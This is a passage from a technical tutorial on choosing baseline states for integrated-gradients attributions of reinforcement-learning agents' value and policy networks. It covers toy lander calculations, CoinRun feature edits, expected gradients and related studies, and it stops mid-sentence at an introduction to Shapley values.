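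If the user knows about a shift in the input, they can correct for it by applying the same shift to the baseline. Both x − x′ and the gradients along the line then stay the same, so the formula gives identical attributions. A baseline chosen in raw units therefore has to go through the same preprocessing as the input. Kindermans and colleagues note that normalising the data to cancel the shift would have prevented many of the failures they report, but they warn that this does not cover every possible transformation.

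They also point out that a person would notice a cat in a picture of a digit, but a comparable error in audio or text would be hard to notice. Errors in state vectors are also hard to notice, because −22.5 for speed doesn't look wrong.

### How much the baseline matters in measured tests

The lander example shows that the baseline can change an explanation completely, but because it is a toy function, it cannot show how often this happens in practice. The measurements below come from outside reinforcement learning, so they are only a rough guide for value networks.

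*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared three baselines using the classifier ResNet18: a black image, an image filled with the average value of each colour channel, and a blurred copy of the input. The comparison used 500 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

The paper's score, DiffID, combines two tests. The insertion test adds pixels from highest to lowest attribution and measures how quickly the classifier's confidence rises. The deletion test removes them in the same order and measures how quickly confidence falls. A good ranking gives high confidence during insertion and low confidence during deletion, so DiffID subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score, and a higher result is better. The subtraction is meant to cancel some of the distortion caused by feeding the classifier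 altered images. In the paper's main ImageNet results for the same classifier, plain IG with a black baseline scored 0.256 on insertion and 0.097 on deletion, for a DiffID of 0.159.

The baseline comparison also included two variants of IG that follow different paths. Guided IG changes the pixels with the smallest gradients first, while Spectral IG, the paper's own method, introduces broad structure before fine detail.

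| Method | Black (zero) | Channel mean | Blurred input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

Replacing the black baseline with a blurred copy of the input nearly doubled plain IG's score, a larger gain than switching to Guided IG and keeping the black baseline. With the blurred baseline, plain IG overtakes Guided IG. The results of comparing attribution methods using only a zero baseline may therefore depend partly on that baseline.

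Guided IG scored highest with the mean baseline and Spectral IG with the black one, so the table does not show that blurring is best in general. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed baseline may limit their method where the right choice is ambiguous, as it is for most state vectors. Blurring also has no obvious equivalent for a lander's height or leg contact.

Goh and colleagues found a smaller effect on 1,000 ImageNet images. They replaced the highest-ranked regions with random noise and measured the area under the curve of the remaining score, where lower is better. On the classifier DenseNet121, a black baseline scored 23.63 and a single random-noise baseline scored 21.51. Averaging over 20 noise baselines lowered this only slightly, to 21.43, so most of the improvement came from replacing black with noise. A second classifier, ResNet152, showed the same pattern. However, the test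 may have favoured the noise baseline, because both the baseline and the replaced regions used uniform noise.

A study of brain recordings found much less sensitivity to the baseline. Šarčević and Frid (2026), in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, trained a network to distinguish 70 people with depression from 70 healthy controls using electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity at the scalp. They planned to compare IG from a zero baseline with IG from random noise with the training data's mean and variance. The rankings of the 19 recording channels agreed closely in every round of cross-validation, and the researchers judged the main patterns reasonably stable. However, their results section describes the second baseline as specific to each subject, so it is not entirely clear which baseline they compared with zero.

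Agreement can be expected here for reasons that would not apply to a raw lander state. The study normalised each channel by subtracting its training mean, so zero was the average signal, although the paper describes it as a complete absence of signal. Noise with the same mean is centred on the same point. The researchers also took absolute values and averaged them over time and across people before ranking the channels, which removes signs and smooths out differences between individual explanations. Doing the same for the lander would hide the fact that height is harmful relative to one baseline and helpful relative to another.

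### When a zero baseline is harmless

A zero baseline is fine when it represents the comparison the user wants. For example, the first row of the lander table is a good answer to the question of what still separates this lander from touchdown, as long as the reader knows that this was the question. Zero is also reasonable when the network learned during training to treat it as "absent", as with the unused history planes in AlphaZero's input.

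A normalised zero can serve as a rough average state, as in the EEG study, if that average is close to situations that occur. But according to *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, when there are many variables, the average is often a state that the system never reaches.

The choice of baseline does not affect how leg contact's attribution differs between two states, as long as both explanations use the same baseline. Leg contact enters V without interacting with height or speed, so its attribution is always 10(c − c′), and changing the baseline shifts it by the same amount in every state. For height and speed, the difference between states can depend on the baseline because the two features interact.

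Evidence that a zero baseline works for another attribution method does not guarantee that it works for plain IG, especially on a state vector in which zero means a finished landing. In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) tested twelve alternatives to zero on two image classifiers. Constant baselines gave results close to those from zero, while other kinds differed more. However, their method divides each change in output among the features according to the squares of their gradients. It does not multiply by each feature's distance from the baseline, the step that makes plain IG give zero to a feature that equals its baseline value.

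## Choosing a single baseline state

The right baseline depends partly on which output of the agent's networks the user wants to explain, so it helps to choose the output before the baseline state.

### Which output to explain

A value network outputs one number per state, so there is only one output to attribute. A Q-value belongs to one action, but it mostly reflects how good the situation is. Suppose the Q-values for firing the engine and for waiting are 50 and 49 in the current state, and 20 and 21 at the baseline. The attributions for firing sum to 30 and those for waiting sum to 28, so both mostly explain why the situation is better than the baseline. To explain why the agent fires, one should attribute the difference between the two Q-values, which rises from −1 at the baseline to 1 in the current state.

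Policies need more care. A policy network usually computes a score z for each action, also called a logit, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_a(x)}}{\sum_b e^{z_b(x)}}$$

Adding the same number to every score multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. The number can vary from state to state. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) shows that adding a function of the input to all the scores can change their gradients arbitrarily without affecting the training loss. IG adds up gradients, so its attributions for a single score can also change arbitrarily.

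*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) uses Grad-CAM, another attribution method, to demonstrate the problem on an image classifier. Altering the network changed the heatmaps computed from its pre-softmax scores without changing its output probabilities.

Suppose policy network A scores firing at 4v and waiting at 2h, where h is the lander's height and v is its downward speed. Network B adds 6h to both scores. The baseline is the start of the episode (h = 1, v = 0), and the current state is h = 0.5, v = 0.5. Both networks give firing a probability of 0.12 at the baseline and 0.73 in the current state.

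| Output explained | Height, network A | Speed, network A | Height, network B | Speed, network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for firing | 0 | +2 | −3 | +2 |
| Score for waiting | −1 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Firing minus waiting | +1 | +2 | +1 | +2 |

The two agents behave identically, but height has no effect on the firing score in network A and a large negative effect in network B. Attributing the difference between the scores gives the same explanation for both networks, because the added term cancels. The difference is also easy to interpret because it equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities.

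The added term doesn't affect probabilities either, but they flatten out near 0 and 1. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) uses classifiers with a planted trigger, so the correct location of the evidence is known. Methods that integrate gradients did better on this benchmark when they explained scores instead of probabilities. A difference between two scores doesn't flatten out this way, so it is a sensible default for policies, although the benchmark results come from image classifiers.

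With more than two actions, the user has to pick an alternative to compare with, such as the agent's second choice or the action a person expected. In a Minigrid task with three actions, researchers explained a small transformer by comparing moving forward with turning right. Leaving out turning left lost little information because the scores for left and right rose and fell together. The logarithm of the chosen action's probability compares that action with all the others at once, and it also cancels any term added equally to every score.

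Some environments have several actions with the same effect. One CoinRun agent had nine actions, three of which did nothing. To explain why such an agent jumps instead of doing nothing, one should add up the probabilities of the three do-nothing actions before taking the logarithm.

### Putting the baseline into words

IG always explains why the output for the current state differs from the output for the baseline. When the output is the difference between two actions' scores, IG explains, for example, why the agent favours firing over waiting more strongly in the current state than in the baseline.

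*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* describes a 2023 experiment by Mamalakis and colleagues in which a network estimated the global mean temperature from a map of one year's temperatures. With a baseline of zero, the attributions explained why the network predicted 15.4°C instead of 0°C, and they covered broad areas of the tropics and subtropics. With the average map for 1850–1880 as the baseline, they explained why 2022 was warmer than the pre-industrial period, and they highlighted land and midlatitude oceans. With a map for 2025, they explained why 2022 was 0.3°C cooler, and they were small. All three baselines were defensible, but someone interested in global warming would have learned little from the first.

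Writing the question down before computing anything is a cheap way to rule out unsuitable baselines. The options below each suit a different question.

### The start of the episode

Using the first observation of an episode as the baseline for later states in that episode explains what has changed since the start. The user only has to save that observation and preprocess it in the same way as the input. The network has usually trained on many similar states, so its output for the baseline should be meaningful. If the game generates its levels at random, the baseline should come from the same episode. Otherwise, the attributions mix the effects of the agent's play with differences between levels.

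An episode's starting state is not always neutral. CartPole episodes begin with the pole almost balanced, so nearly every later state looks worse by comparison. Chess begins roughly level, which suits a value function better, but by the endgame most of the pieces are gone, and an explanation of the current threats also has to account for all the earlier captures. The starting state therefore works best as a baseline in short episodes or early in long ones.

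Using the initial state as the baseline also hides anything that has been there since the first step, such as a wall blocking the agent's route. The final state of the episode is a riskier baseline because training may never have constrained the network's output there.

### The average state

An average state is a suitable baseline for finding what is unusual about a situation. One can compute it by recording the trained agent over many episodes and averaging each feature. A feature near its average then gets little attribution.

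The average may be an impossible state, like the lander's 30% leg contact, and it can also distort the comparison. Suppose a car passes one metre to the left of an obstacle in half the episodes and one metre to the right in the rest. Its average position is inside the obstacle. If the value network scores that position as a crash, both real positions look excellent by comparison.

The Lorenz-63 system, the simple convection model used in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, has a similar structure. Its states trace a two-lobed butterfly shape. In raw coordinates, zero is an unstable resting point that the system never visits as it moves around this shape. After normalisation, zero is the mean, which the system may not be able to reach either. Attributions from an unvisited baseline explain the change from a state that does not occur in the system's motion.

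For weather models, the study suggests more realistic baselines, such as the average for that day of the year, a reference forecast or another run from the same set of forecasts. An equivalent for a game would be the average over states at the same stage of play. A simpler fix is to use the recorded state closest to the average. Distances should be measured on normalised features, or features with large numerical ranges will dominate them.

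### The previous time step

The previous observation is a good baseline for explaining a sudden change in output. The attributions sum to the change over that one step, and the line between the two observations is usually short, so it is less likely to pass through strange inputs.

The preceding frame would be a useful baseline for explaining sudden changes in one CoinRun agent's value output, which was roughly its estimated chance of finishing the level. The value once rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. Another time, it fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw. With the preceding frame as the baseline, the attributions would sum to +3 percentage points in the first case and −9 in the second, and would cover only the pixels that had changed.

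An enemy standing still in front of the agent may be the main reason for a low value, but it gets zero attribution because it hasn't changed since the last frame. In scrolling games, objects can receive attribution just because they have shifted on screen. CoinRun keeps the agent in the centre of the picture, so when the agent moves, the whole scene shifts and many pixels change. A wall can then receive attribution along its edges even if it matters no more than before.

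A fall in value also doesn't always mean that the agent's situation has worsened. The value counts only future rewards, so when the agent collects a reward, the value drops by about that amount. Anyone explaining a drop should check the reward for that step first.

### The same scene without one object

To find out what an enemy contributes to the agent's decision, one can compare the scene with the same scene without the enemy. The best way to produce the second scene is to delete the enemy in the simulator and generate the observation again. Painting over the enemy in the image can leave an outline or hide something behind it. Removing only the enemy's own entries from a state vector may leave other features that depend on it unchanged, such as a count of nearby threats.

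The enemy's total effect is F(with enemy) − F(without enemy). Computing it takes two runs of the network and no gradients. IG is worth using only if the user also wants to break that total down, for example between the enemy's position and its speed.

Removing one object can change more than intended. In one of the CoinRun agent's failures, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw and the agent drifted too far to the right. Deleting that enemy would reveal the buzzsaw, so the comparison would measure both changes together. Some objects, such as a king in chess, can't be removed.

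### A state where the agent acts differently

If the agent turned left when someone expected it to turn right, a natural baseline is a state where it does turn right. One can search the recorded episodes for the most similar such state and explain the difference between the two scores. The attributions show which features account for the change in preference.

Vu, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Integrated Gradients*, make a similar choice for pathology slides, which are large microscope images used to look for cancer. Their classifiers divide each slide into patches and turn each patch into a list of features. For a slide with a tumour, the baseline consists of patches sampled from slides without one.

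They had found problems with the usual alternatives. A zero vector might have an unintended meaning among the learned features, and the average patch was biased towards the most common class. Random patches could come from the same class as the input, which left little contrast. The same objections apply when an agent takes one action most of the time, because an average or random state will usually be one where it takes that action.

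Vu and colleagues also change the output that they explain. Instead of one score, they use the squared distance between all the scores at a point and all the scores at the baseline:

$$\mathrm{CIG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\big\lVert z\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big) - z(x')\big\rVert^2\,d\alpha$$

These attributions sum to ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖². The sum is never negative, so it shows how far the scores moved but not which action gained. It also depends on terms that don't affect the softmax, so in the firing example it is 5 for network A and 17 for network B even though the two policies are identical. The opposite-class baseline is useful for a policy, but the signed difference between two actions' scores is a better output to explain.

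The paper's comparison doesn't test the baseline, because every IG-based method used the same one. The test began with patches from the opposite class and replaced them with the slide's own patches, highest attribution first, while measuring how often the classifier gave the right answer. On breast cancer slides with a classifier called CLAM, the contrastive method scored 0.950 and plain IG scored 0.891. A plain gradient, which needs no baseline, scored 0.893. With a simpler classifier, the contrastive method and plain IG scored almost the same, at 0.965 and 0.962. Plain IG gained nothing over the gradient in these two tests, so the case for an opposite-class baseline depends on the argument about contrast.

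A game may have many states where the agent acts differently, and using them as baselines can produce conflicting explanations. It's worth trying the nearest few. If the results conflict, averaging over several baselines is safer than picking the one with the neatest result.

### A state where the policy is undecided

If the baseline is a state in which the agent has no preference between two actions, integrated gradients can explain the whole of its preference in the current state. The two actions' scores are equal at that baseline, so the attributions for the difference between them sum to the full difference in the current state.

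Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, defines a baseline along these lines for classifiers. Entropy measures how evenly a network spreads its probabilities:

$$H(x) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\log \pi(a \mid x)$$

Entropy is zero when one option has probability 1 and highest when all options are equally likely. Tan adjusts a starting input by gradient ascent to maximize the entropy. The result doesn't depend on the input being explained, so one search provides a baseline for all of a network's predictions.

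To test the idea, Tan built small tabular datasets in which the relevant features were known, then tried every constant baseline in the valid range. IG was most accurate with baselines near the entropy peak. Handwritten digits had no known correct attributions, so Tan combined 17 attribution methods as a substitute. The best constant baseline again tended to lie near the peak, although the match was looser for some networks. The peak was close to zero for two networks, which may explain why zero baselines often work on such data. For two others, the peak was farther from zero, and the best baseline shifted in the same direction.

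Tan's removal test gave mixed results. On a simple digit classifier, the maximum-entropy baseline scored 0.321 on average, compared with 0.272 for zero (higher is better). On a convolutional network, zero scored slightly higher, at 0.531 against 0.511, although a version of the maximum-entropy baseline with the same value in every pixel scored 0.542. The test may have favoured Tan's baseline because it measured the change in entropy and replaced removed pixels with those of the maximum-entropy input.

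For an agent, the main weakness of gradient ascent is that it can produce an input unlike any real state. Equal probabilities there may only mean that the network has no basis for choosing an action. It is safer to search the recorded states for one where the probabilities are nearly equal. Even then, they may be nearly equal because both actions are good, both are hopeless, or the choice hardly matters. In CoinRun, for example, pressing left or right has less effect while the agent is in the air.

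Requiring a tie between the actions also doesn't determine the baseline, because many states are tied and they can give different attributions. In the firing example, the scores 4v and 2h are equal at h = 0.6, v = 0.3 and also at h = 1, v = 0.5. The current state, with h and v both 0.5, favours firing by 1 point. With the first tied state as the baseline, height receives 0.2 of that point and speed receives 0.8. With the second, height receives the full point and speed receives nothing, because the baseline and the current state have the same speed.

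Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, choose a separate baseline for each input. Their method samples points on the decision boundary, where the classifier scores the classes equally, and selects one using a fixed criterion. They warn that if the baseline is far from the data, attributions mostly reflect the input's distance from the baseline and look similar for both classes. They tested the method only on synthetic data, so it remains unclear how well the search works with many features.

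Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, define the baseline only by the predictions the network should make for it. The target can be equal probabilities for every class, a tie between two chosen classes, or a preference for a particular alternative. Their method changes the input step by step to move the network's predictions towards the target. A two-way tie would suit a question about two actions. The search may stop short of the target, and completeness holds for the input it reaches, so the user should check the probabilities there and whether that input still looks like a state from the game.

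### Zero in a hidden layer

One can also apply IG to a network's activations instead of its input. In 2020, researchers did this for an agent trained on CoinRun for about 2 billion time steps. The agent saw 64×64-pixel images and received a reward only for reaching the coin. To explain its value output, the researchers applied IG to the third of its five convolutional layers, where the features tended to correspond to objects such as coins, enemies and buzzsaws.

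Write a = A(x) for the activations in that layer and F for the rest of the network, so that V(x) = F(A(x)). The attribution to activation i is

$$a_i\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha a)}{\partial a_i}\,d\alpha$$

This is ordinary IG with a baseline of zero, and the attributions sum to V(x) − F(0). The researchers approximated the integral with ten points. They described positive attributions as good news, meaning features that made the agent expect to reach the coin, and negative ones as bad news.

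Zero activations were chosen as the baseline because they worked well in practice and because F(0) was of the same order as the average value. This baseline is quite different from a black frame, which in CoinRun depicts full speed left and down. In a layer where activations cannot go below zero, a zero can reasonably mean that the network has not detected the feature. But the whole layer might never be inactive at once, since every frame contains something. A plausible output at zero also does not guarantee that the network behaves sensibly along the path between the baseline and the actual activations.

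Most of the attributions made sense, but some had an unexpected sign. In one frame, the buzzsaw feature had a positive attribution in one position and a negative one right beside it. The researchers' best guess was that the network had split credit oddly between features that often appear together. For example, coins and long walls both appear at the end of a level. If seeing the end should add 2 points to the value, the network could add 1 for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both would work in ordinary play, but in the second case the wall's negative attribution would accurately describe the network, so changing the baseline would not necessarily remove it.

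The researchers then tested whether the features did what their attributions suggested. They edited the next layer's weights so that it ignored the buzzsaw feature, and separately did the same for the feature for enemies moving left. They ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded why it failed.

| Cause of failure | Original agent | Buzzsaw feature removed | Left-moving enemy feature removed |
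|---|---|---|---|
| Buzzsaw | 0.37% | 12.76% | 0.36% |
| Enemy moving left | 0.16% | 0.16% | 4.69% |
| Enemy moving right | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.97% |
| Several causes or other | 0.08% | 0.05% | 0.07% |

Buzzsaw failures rose about 34-fold while other failures barely changed, which is strong evidence that the feature helped the agent avoid buzzsaws. It wasn't the only feature that helped, because the original agent failed on 32.20% of levels when the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible.

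The edit also partly supports the zero baseline, since it is almost the same as setting one feature to zero. After the edit, the agent behaved as if it often failed to see buzzsaws, so zero seemed to mean "not detected" for that feature. The experiment did not test setting every feature in a layer to zero, or whether each attribution had the right size and sign.

Hidden-layer attributions are only useful if people can tell what the features represent. Two of the researchers judged between 4% and 53% of the features to be interpretable in agents trained on 100 levels, depending on the judge and the training run, and between 70% and 96% in agents trained on 100,000 levels. They were not fully blind to the number of levels and called the results illustrative. Still, for an agent trained on a few fixed levels, a baseline in the input may be easier to explain.

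### Zero or mean activations in language models

More recent work uses the same approach on language models, treating the model as a policy and each generated token, a word or part of a word, as an action. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcome to Representation*, introduced Integrated Policy Gradient to find the internal components that help a model solve maths problems. The output to explain is the expected reward, for example the chance of a correct final answer. The attribution to component i is

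$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(h_{t,i}-h'_{t,i})\int_0^1 \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial}{\partial h_{t,i}}\log\pi\big(a_t \mid s_t;\,h'_t+\alpha(h_t-h'_t)\big)\,A_t\right]d\alpha$$

Here h is the model's internal activation at step t, h′ is its baseline, and the advantage A measures how much better the chosen token turned out than expected. The usual choices for h′ are zero and the average activation over a dataset. With zero, the attribution measures what a component contributes compared with being switched off, while with the average it measures what the component contributes compared with its usual level of activity.

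In the paper's derivation, the attributions sum to the expected reward with the original activations minus the expected reward at the baseline. The proof has the model generate new answers at every point on the path. The method is meant to avoid rerunning the model for each changed activation, so in practice the attributions probably sum to this difference only approximately.

Li and colleagues mainly used zero as the baseline. When they set the highest-ranked features to zero, the model's accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 63.0% to 28.8%. Setting random features to zero reduced it only to 59.8%.

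They also compared three baselines (zero, the mean and random noise) on a model that normally solved 82.41% of a set of school maths problems. For each baseline, they selected the highest-ranked components and then either strengthened or weakened them. Strengthening raised accuracy to between 84.0% and 84.6% for all three, so it hardly distinguished the baselines. Weakening reduced accuracy to 10.69% with the zero baseline and 21.15% with the mean, but only to 78.16% with noise.

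The researchers concluded that the method is highly robust if the baseline is reasonable. That seems fair for strengthening, but the gap between 10.69% and 21.15% is not trivial, and the comparison covers only one model and one dataset. Weakening a component also moves it towards zero, which may favour a zero baseline. The results are more useful as evidence that a poor baseline can pass one test and clearly fail another.

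### Matching the baseline to the question

| Question | Output to explain | Baseline | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has changed since the episode began? | Value, or difference between two actions | First observation of the same episode | The start may be unusually good or bad |
| What is unusual about this situation? | Value | Recorded state closest to the average, ideally from the same stage of play | The average itself may be impossible |
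| Why did the output just change? | Value, or difference between two actions | Previous observation | Threats that have not changed get zero |
| What does this object contribute? | Any output | Same simulator state without the object | Removing it may reveal or change something else |
| Why this action and not that one? | Difference between the two actions' scores | Similar recorded state where the agent takes the other action | Several such states may disagree |
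| Why does the agent have a preference at all? | Difference between two actions' scores | Similar recorded state where the two are nearly tied | Different ties give different explanations |
| Which internal features raise or lower the value? | Value | Zero in a hidden layer, after checking the output there | The layer may never be all zero |
| Which components of a language model help it succeed? | Expected reward | Zero or average activation | One test may miss a poor baseline |

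## Averaging over many baseline states

Several baseline states may suit a question equally well and still give different explanations. The user can compute IG from each one and average the attributions, which compares the current state with a reference distribution, a set of states with a weight for each.

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) named this method expected gradients in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* explains that the user now assumes an unknown pixel could have any of the values in the distribution, rather than assuming it is black, as with a single black baseline.

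### How expected gradients works

Write D for the reference distribution. The attribution to feature i is

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

The symbol 𝔼 means an average, taken here over baselines x′ drawn from D and over values of α spread evenly between 0 and 1. For any one baseline, averaging over α gives plain IG, so the whole expression is the average of IG over D. To estimate it:

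1. Draw a baseline x′ from D and a random number α between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the gradient at the point x′ + α(x − x′).
3. Multiply each feature's gradient by x_i − x′_i.
4. Repeat k times and average the results.

Each repetition needs only one gradient computation, but its estimate is noisy. In the lander example, with the start of the episode as the only baseline, a single draw of α gives height an attribution of 20 − 15α, which can be anywhere from 5 to 20, while the exact value is 12.5.

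Erion and colleagues found that one draw was enough when they used attributions to guide a network's training, because the noise averaged out over many training steps. Explaining a single state requires more draws. Erion and colleagues used 100 for their example images, and *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* used 500. The article found that, with the same number of samples, expected gradients converges more slowly than IG from one baseline.

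Completeness now involves the average output over the reference distribution:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{EG}_i(x) = F(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\big[F(x')\big]$$

With a finite number of draws, this holds only approximately. The user can check it as for plain IG, replacing the output at the baseline with the average output over a large sample from D. A small gap does not prove that k is large enough, because errors in different features can cancel out. It is therefore also worth repeating the calculation with fresh draws.

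Erion and colleagues compared expected gradients with plain IG on synthetic data with correlated features, using 18 scores that measure how keeping or removing the highest-ranked features changes a model's output. Expected gradients did better on 17 of them. The reported p-value of 0.000072 treats the scores as 18 independent trials, but they overlap heavily. The margins were small, for example 3.731 against 3.667 on the first score. Both methods did far better than the plain gradient, which scored 0.096.

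### Why this differs from using the average state

Averaging the explanations from several baseline states is different from explaining from a single average state. For example, the lander from before is at (0.5, 0.5, 0) with a value of 65, and the reference distribution could consist of the start of the episode, (1, 0, 0), and the typical flight state, (0.8, 0.6, 0).

| Method | Output compared with | Height | Speed | Sum |
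|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two explanations | 60.4, the mean of the two values | +7.3 | −2.7 | +4.6 |
| One explanation from the midpoint (0.9, 0.3, 0) | 62.2, the value of the midpoint | +6.4 | −3.6 | +2.8 |

The two rows would match if the value function were linear. Here height and speed interact, so the value at the midpoint of the two states differs from the average of their values.

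The gap is small here because the midpoint is an ordinary state. It can be much larger when the average state is impossible, such as one that puts a car inside an obstacle it normally passes on the left or right. Expected gradients evaluates the network only at real baselines and along the lines from them, not at that average.

Using many baselines also reduces the blind spot, because a feature that matches one baseline can still get credit from the others. Leg contact gets zero in both rows of the table because the legs are off the ground in both baselines. If the question is about leg contact, the baseline distribution has to include landed states.

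### Whose states to sample

In supervised learning, the training set is an obvious source of baselines. An agent has no such fixed dataset, because the states it encounters depend on how it acts. Someone explaining an agent therefore has to choose whose experience to draw baselines from.

The table shows attributions for the same lander, computed from four samples of baseline states. The samples are invented and far too small for real use, but they make the arithmetic easy to check. The table omits leg contact because the lander is airborne in every baseline.

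| Source of baselines | Height and speed of each baseline | Height | Speed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) | +7.3 | −2.7 | +4.6 |
| Random policy | (0.8, 0.8), (0.2, 1) | +0.9 | +12.9 | +13.8 |
| Replay buffer | All four of the above | +4.1 | +5.1 | +9.2 |
| Current policy, same height | (0.5, 0.3), (0.5, 0.4) | 0 | −4.5 | −4.5 |

**The current policy's states** show how the state being explained differs from those the agent usually faces. To collect them, one runs the trained agent for many episodes and samples time steps at random. Neighbouring time steps are nearly identical, so 200 states from 200 episodes are much more informative than 200 from one. Random sampling also gives longer phases more weight, so an agent that hovers for most of each episode will have mostly hovering baselines.

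**A random policy's states**, used as baselines, show how the current situation differs from unskilled play. A lander that fires its engines at random tends to fall fast, so almost any controlled descent gets a large positive attribution for speed. This comparison can help show what the agent has learned, but it can't explain why one controlled descent is better than another. The network may also have seen few such states since early in training, so its outputs for them are worth checking.

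**The replay buffer** stores the past experience that many agents learn from. Its states are convenient, and the network has trained on them, but they come from a mixture of older policies and deliberate exploration. An explanation that uses them as baselines compares the current state with the agent's training history, and it can change when new experience replaces old, even if the network stays the same. In the table, speed looks helpful with baselines from the buffer but harmful with baselines from the current policy's own states.

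Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as one of the problems that set reinforcement learning apart. When an agent's behaviour changes, explanations of it have to change too. But if running the agent is expensive, the only available states may come from agents that behaved differently.

**States from the same phase** show what is unusual for this point in the game. In the last row, the lander is falling faster than the agent normally does at half height, so its speed gets a negative attribution. This is often the most useful comparison late in a long game, where the opening position is a poor baseline. But the feature that defines the phase, here height, gets zero attribution because every baseline has the same height as the state being explained.

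### When opposite effects cancel

Suppose the reference distribution contains one lander hovering at half height, (0.5, 0, 0), and one falling at full speed at the same height, (0.5, 1, 0). The current lander's speed receives an attribution of −15 points relative to the first and +15 relative to the second. The average is zero, the same as for a feature that has no effect on the network's output.

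The average attribution of zero is correct, since this lander's speed is neither better nor worse overall than the speeds in the baseline distribution. But a reader who takes zero to mean "unimportant" will be misled. The user can avoid this by computing a full IG explanation from each baseline and reporting the spread of the attributions as well as their mean. This takes more compute than drawing one α per baseline, but with only one α each, it is hard to tell real disagreement between baselines from sampling noise.

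If the attributions fall into clear groups, a separate explanation for each group is better than one average. For the lander, one explanation would compare the state with hovering and the other with falling at full speed. Averaging absolute values would also show that speed matters, but the attributions would lose their signs and no longer satisfy completeness.

### A test in particle physics

The most direct comparison between an averaged baseline and a zero baseline on measured features, rather than images, comes from physics. In *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients*, Bardhan, Neeraj and colleagues (2024) trained a small network to distinguish simulated collisions that produce a pair of hypothetical heavy quarks (the "signal") from ten kinds of collision that known physics produces (the "background"). The inputs included momenta, masses and the distances between particles,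 and the dataset had about a million collisions.

As in a lander, zero was a poor baseline because some features can never be zero, an angle of zero is a specific direction, and the all-zero vector does not generally describe a physical event. The researchers wanted to know what makes signal differ from background, so they used 200 background collisions as baselines, about 20 from each process. They computed IG from these baselines for 5,000 signal collisions and averaged the results into one ranking of features. A second version weighted each background process by how often it occurs at the Large Hadron Collider.

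They then retrained the network on only the k highest-ranked features. The rankings from both averaged baselines gave better sensitivity to the signal than the zero baseline's ranking, and higher accuracy until k reached about 15. Performance levelled off at around 12 features, and the weighted version did slightly better than the unweighted one.

All three methods ranked the total momentum perpendicular to the beam first. The zero baseline left the lepton's momentum and the missing energy out of its top features, although the researchers expected both to be high in signal collisions. The zero baseline and the unweighted average both placed the masses of certain particle jets in their top five, even though those masses barely separate signal from background. The weighted average ranked them much lower.

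The retraining test measures whether the chosen features are useful for the task. The original network may not have relied on those features, because a new network can use either of two features that carry the same information. A simpler test that removed features without retraining showed no clear pattern, probably because so many features overlapped. The study is still good evidence against using zero by default on this kind of input. It also suggests that the weighting of baselines matters. An agent's user faces the same decision when choosing between equal numbers of states from each phase and the proportions found in actual play.

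### Requiring a neutral average output

One might try to choose the reference distribution by requiring the network's average prediction over it to be neutral, so that the attributions account for everything that moves the prediction away from neutral. Martino and Tschiatschek's equal-probability target is based on a similar idea.

A value function has no neutral output equivalent to equal probabilities. In a task that never ends, adding 1 to every reward raises every value by 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor by which the agent discounts each further step. With γ = 0.99, all values rise by 100, but the best policy stays the same. A value of zero therefore cannot be neutral in both versions of the task. The mean value under the current policy is a more sensible reference point, but the average value over any large random sample of that policy's states will automatically be close to it.

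In games scored from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, a value of zero naturally means a balanced position. But a distribution of baseline states can average zero without containing any balanced positions, if half of them are won and half are lost.

Choosing baseline states whose average value is neutral does not determine the explanation either. Suppose we treat 60 as neutral for the lander. The start of the episode has a value of 60. A lander about to crash, (0, 1, 0), has a value of 40, and one hovering at half height, (0.5, 0, 0), has a value of 80, so these two states also average 60.

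| Reference distribution | Average value | Height | Speed | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the episode | 60 | +12.5 | −7.5 | +5 |
| About to crash, and hovering | 60 | +1.25 | +3.75 | +5 |

The attributions have the same total, as completeness requires, but the attribution to speed changes sign. Neutrality works better as a criterion when the output is the difference between two actions' scores, because zero then means that the policy scores both actions equally. It still constrains only the total, and the user has to justify the choice of baseline states separately.

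### The link to Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its players. To apply them to a network, one treats the features as players and imagines learning their values one at a time, in every possible order. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in output when its value becomes known. With n features, it is

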